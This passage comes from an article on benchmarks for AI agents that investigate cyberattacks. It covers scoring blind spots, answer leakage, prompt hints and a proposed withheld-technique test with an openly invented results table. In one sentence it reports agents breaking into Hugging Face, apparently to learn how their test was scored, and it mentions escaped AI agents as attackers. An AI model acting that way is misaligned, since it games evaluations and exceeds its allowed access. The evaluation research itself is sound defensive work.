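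An agent's search can be incomplete because the agent never thought of an action, or because it thought of the action but didn't find the evidence. Reports in APTInvestBench have a separate section for hypotheses the agent can't support. If a missed action appeared there, the agent had thought of it. But the main score doesn't count that section, so nobody knows how often this happened.

### Correct findings that earn no credit

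All these attacks used techniques that defenders already knew, and the answer keys reflect this. To get credit for a persistence mechanism in AuditBench, a model must give the right time and ATT&CK technique name. Suppose a model finds four of five listed mechanisms and raises no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.89. It then correctly reports another mechanism that ATT&CK doesn't list. The key contains no match for it, so the scoring software counts it as a false alarm and F1 falls to 0.80.

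Something similar may have happened with activity that ATT&CK does cover. Anand and colleagues examined the 19 most widely shared false alarms and judged that four involved security-relevant activity that would be hard to classify without more context. In one, a script opened a connection to another machine. The creators of the original data had labelled the activity harmless, and Anand and colleagues kept their labels.

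Other benchmarks also fail to credit some real findings, for different reasons. Chona and colleagues derived their answers from Sigma rules, which defenders write to pick out suspicious log entries, so an event that no rule matches can't earn a point. In SecRespond, a real finding outside the 280 checkpoints adds nothing to the score.

*CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 450 sets of logs without any clues and asks them to reconstruct the attacks, including the ATT&CK techniques. The paper also presents an investigator that checks its conclusions by re-enacting them. For each technique it has identified, it runs the matching test from Atomic Red Team, a public collection of scripts organised by ATT&CK technique. An attack without an ATT&CK identifier would have no script to run, so the investigator would have the least support for its most original conclusions.

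### Unseen attacks and unlisted ones

No published experiment appears to measure how often a language-model investigator proposes attacker behaviour that ATT&CK lacks. *GenTI* (2026) reports results for "unseen" attacks, but its model has a different task, writing rules that detect attacks in network traffic. Further training and other changes raised the share of unseen attacks that the rules detected from about 45% to 87.4%, and the share of known attacks from about 92% to 98.2%. The unseen attacks were missing from the rules used in training, but ATT&CK may well list them. A rule can also match suspicious traffic without anyone proposing an explanation for it.

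Benchmarks for threat hunting, in which defenders search for intruders without waiting for an alert, also tend to rely on recorded knowledge. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) takes its data from vulnerability databases and threat-intelligence platforms. One of its tasks is to identify the techniques of known attack groups.

Another kind of evidence would be a technique that a model described during an investigation before MITRE added it to ATT&CK. None of these benchmarks tests for this. A reliably dated example would show that it is possible, but not how often it happens or how many wrong ideas the model also produces.

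### A test with withheld techniques

Researchers could measure this directly with attacks that became public after the models' training data ends. They would stage each attack on a test network, collect the logs and write down the true explanation in plain words before giving the case to any model. They should date each attack by the first public description of the behaviour, not by when it received an ATT&CK identifier. They should also confirm that the logs contain enough evidence to identify the attack, as APTInvestBench does, because otherwise any correct answer would be a guess.

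Researchers would then give the same cases to a plain investigator and to versions that each add one remedy: a proposer, a challenger, an ensemble of different models or an open prompt. Each version should have the same total budget for model calls and searches. Otherwise, an ensemble of five models could win simply because it costs five times as much. The plain investigator could spend the extra money on more searches or a longer list.

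Every version would submit a ranked list of explanations before searching and again at the end, and the researchers would keep all the lists in between. They could then tell whether an investigator that missed the true explanation never proposed it or proposed it and later rejected it, perhaps after a failed search.

The judges who decide whether a list contains the true explanation should not know which version wrote the list. They should not count a vague entry such as "unknown malware". They should also be able to correct the answer key if a model finds something real that the researchers missed.

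Three scores would cover the main results:

Coverage at k = cases with the true explanation among the first k hypotheses ÷ all attack cases

Added coverage = coverage at k with a remedy − coverage at k of the plain investigator

False leads per true one = false leads ÷ cases with the true explanation among the first k hypotheses

A false lead is a wrong hypothesis that search results appear to support. Limiting the list to the first k hypotheses prevents a model from scoring well by listing hundreds.

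The gap in Hugging Face's first account concerned who was behind the attack, so a test limited to new techniques would not cover it. The researchers could add cases that combine familiar techniques with an unusual actor, such as an escaped AI agent, and score them separately.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the researchers stage 40 attacks with withheld techniques, add 40 harmless cases, and set k at 5. All the numbers in this table are invented.

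| Version | True explanation in first five, out of 40 | Coverage at 5 | Added coverage | False leads | False leads per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain investigator | 10 | 25% | – | 20 | 2 |
| Proposer | 16 | 40% | 15 points | 48 | 3 |
| Challenger | 9 | 22.5% | −2.5 points | 9 | 1 |
| Different models | 14 | 35% | 10 points | 56 | 4 |
| Open prompt | 15 | 37.5% | 12.5 points | 30 | 2 |

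The proposer has the highest coverage, but the open prompt may be the better choice. Compared with the plain investigator, the proposer finds six more true explanations and produces 28 more false leads, or about 4.7 for each additional true explanation. The open prompt finds five more true explanations and produces 10 more false leads, or two for each. The ratio of false leads to true explanations should not be the only basis for choosing, because the challenger has the lowest ratio even though it loses one of the true explanations.

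Forty attacks would also be too few to establish these differences. Suppose the proposer covers eight attacks that the plain investigator missed and misses two that the investigator covered, which gives the net gain of six. If the proposer made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. With 120 attacks and a split of 24 to 6, the figure would be about 0.1%.

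Finding 120 new attacks that differ from one another could be the hardest part of the test. Staging fewer attacks on three networks each would provide less information, because a model that fails to suggest a technique on one network will probably fail on the others. Researchers could invent some attacks, but those might not resemble real intrusions.

Repeated runs are also needed because, with only one run per case, evaluators could easily mistake ordinary variation between runs for the effect of a remedy. When Wang and colleagues removed the network logs in APTInvestBench, the share of actions with enough cited evidence fell by only 1.6 percentage points. But 35.5% of the actions that agents had previously supported lost that support, even though the remaining logs could still establish them. Newly supported actions made up for most of the loss. Each comparison used two separate runs, so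 some of this turnover may be ordinary variation.

### Leaked answers

If a model's training data described an attack, listing that attack shows memory rather than discovery. In the invented example, suppose one member of the ensemble was trained on newer data than the others, and that data described four of the 14 attacks the ensemble covered. If no other member listed those four, the ensemble would have covered 10 out of 40 without them, the same as the plain investigator. The apparent benefit of mixing models would then have come from one model's newer training data.

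Models may have memorised attacks from public test material. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) tested seven models on 347 attacks from Atomic Red Team, could not rule out that the models had memorised some of them, and suggests using newly written attacks in future. Anand and colleagues also followed Atomic Red Team's steps for their own staged attacks. Chona and colleagues changed names and times, which hides a particular recording but not the published technique behind it.

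Researchers could check for leaks by asking each model about a technique without showing it any logs, and dropping the case if the model describes the technique correctly. This check would miss a model that recognises an attack from its traces without knowing its name. The agents should also have no access to the web or to the scoring files. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were apparently trying to learn how their test was scored. Once the researchers publish the cases, later models may train on them, so the researchers would need new attacks to test each new generation.

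### Prompts that give the answer away

A prompt can also give the agent ideas that it is supposed to come up with itself. In SecRespond, the prompt for Windows machines lists places to look, including scheduled tasks, event subscriptions and a registry setting that makes Windows start one program in place of another. On one of the two Windows machines, those three places held three of the attacker's five persistence mechanisms. An agent could check them by following the prompt, without thinking of them itself. The prompt also says that the server is compromised, so the agent doesn't have to consider whether an attack took place.

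Anand and colleagues made their prompts more specific by examining false alarms from their own benchmark and adding examples of the behaviour sought. GPT-5 mini's F1 for persistence rose from 0.12 to 0.58 on condensed logs, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. This is a sensible way to improve a working tool, but a test of discovery can't give the model examples drawn from the test's own answers.

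A starting clue also narrows the task. In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), the agent starts each question with one point in a chain of evidence and must find another. The best model scored 0.606 out of 1, far above the 3.8% in Chona and colleagues' test, although the two benchmarks also differ in their logs, models and scoring. Agents in Chona and colleagues' test may also have had some help. Chona and colleagues say that the agents received no hints, but Black Hat MEA says that they received a "threat briefing". If the briefing described what the intruders were likely to do, it supplied some of the hypotheses.

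Hints bias the comparison most when only one version receives them. Someone who knows that a withheld attack abuses an AI assistant's access might write an open prompt that says "consider automated tools acting for the user". The open prompt would then beat the plain investigator because of that phrase, but the researchers might instead credit its instruction to look beyond ATT&CK. To prevent this, the prompt writers should finish their work before anyone selects the attacks.
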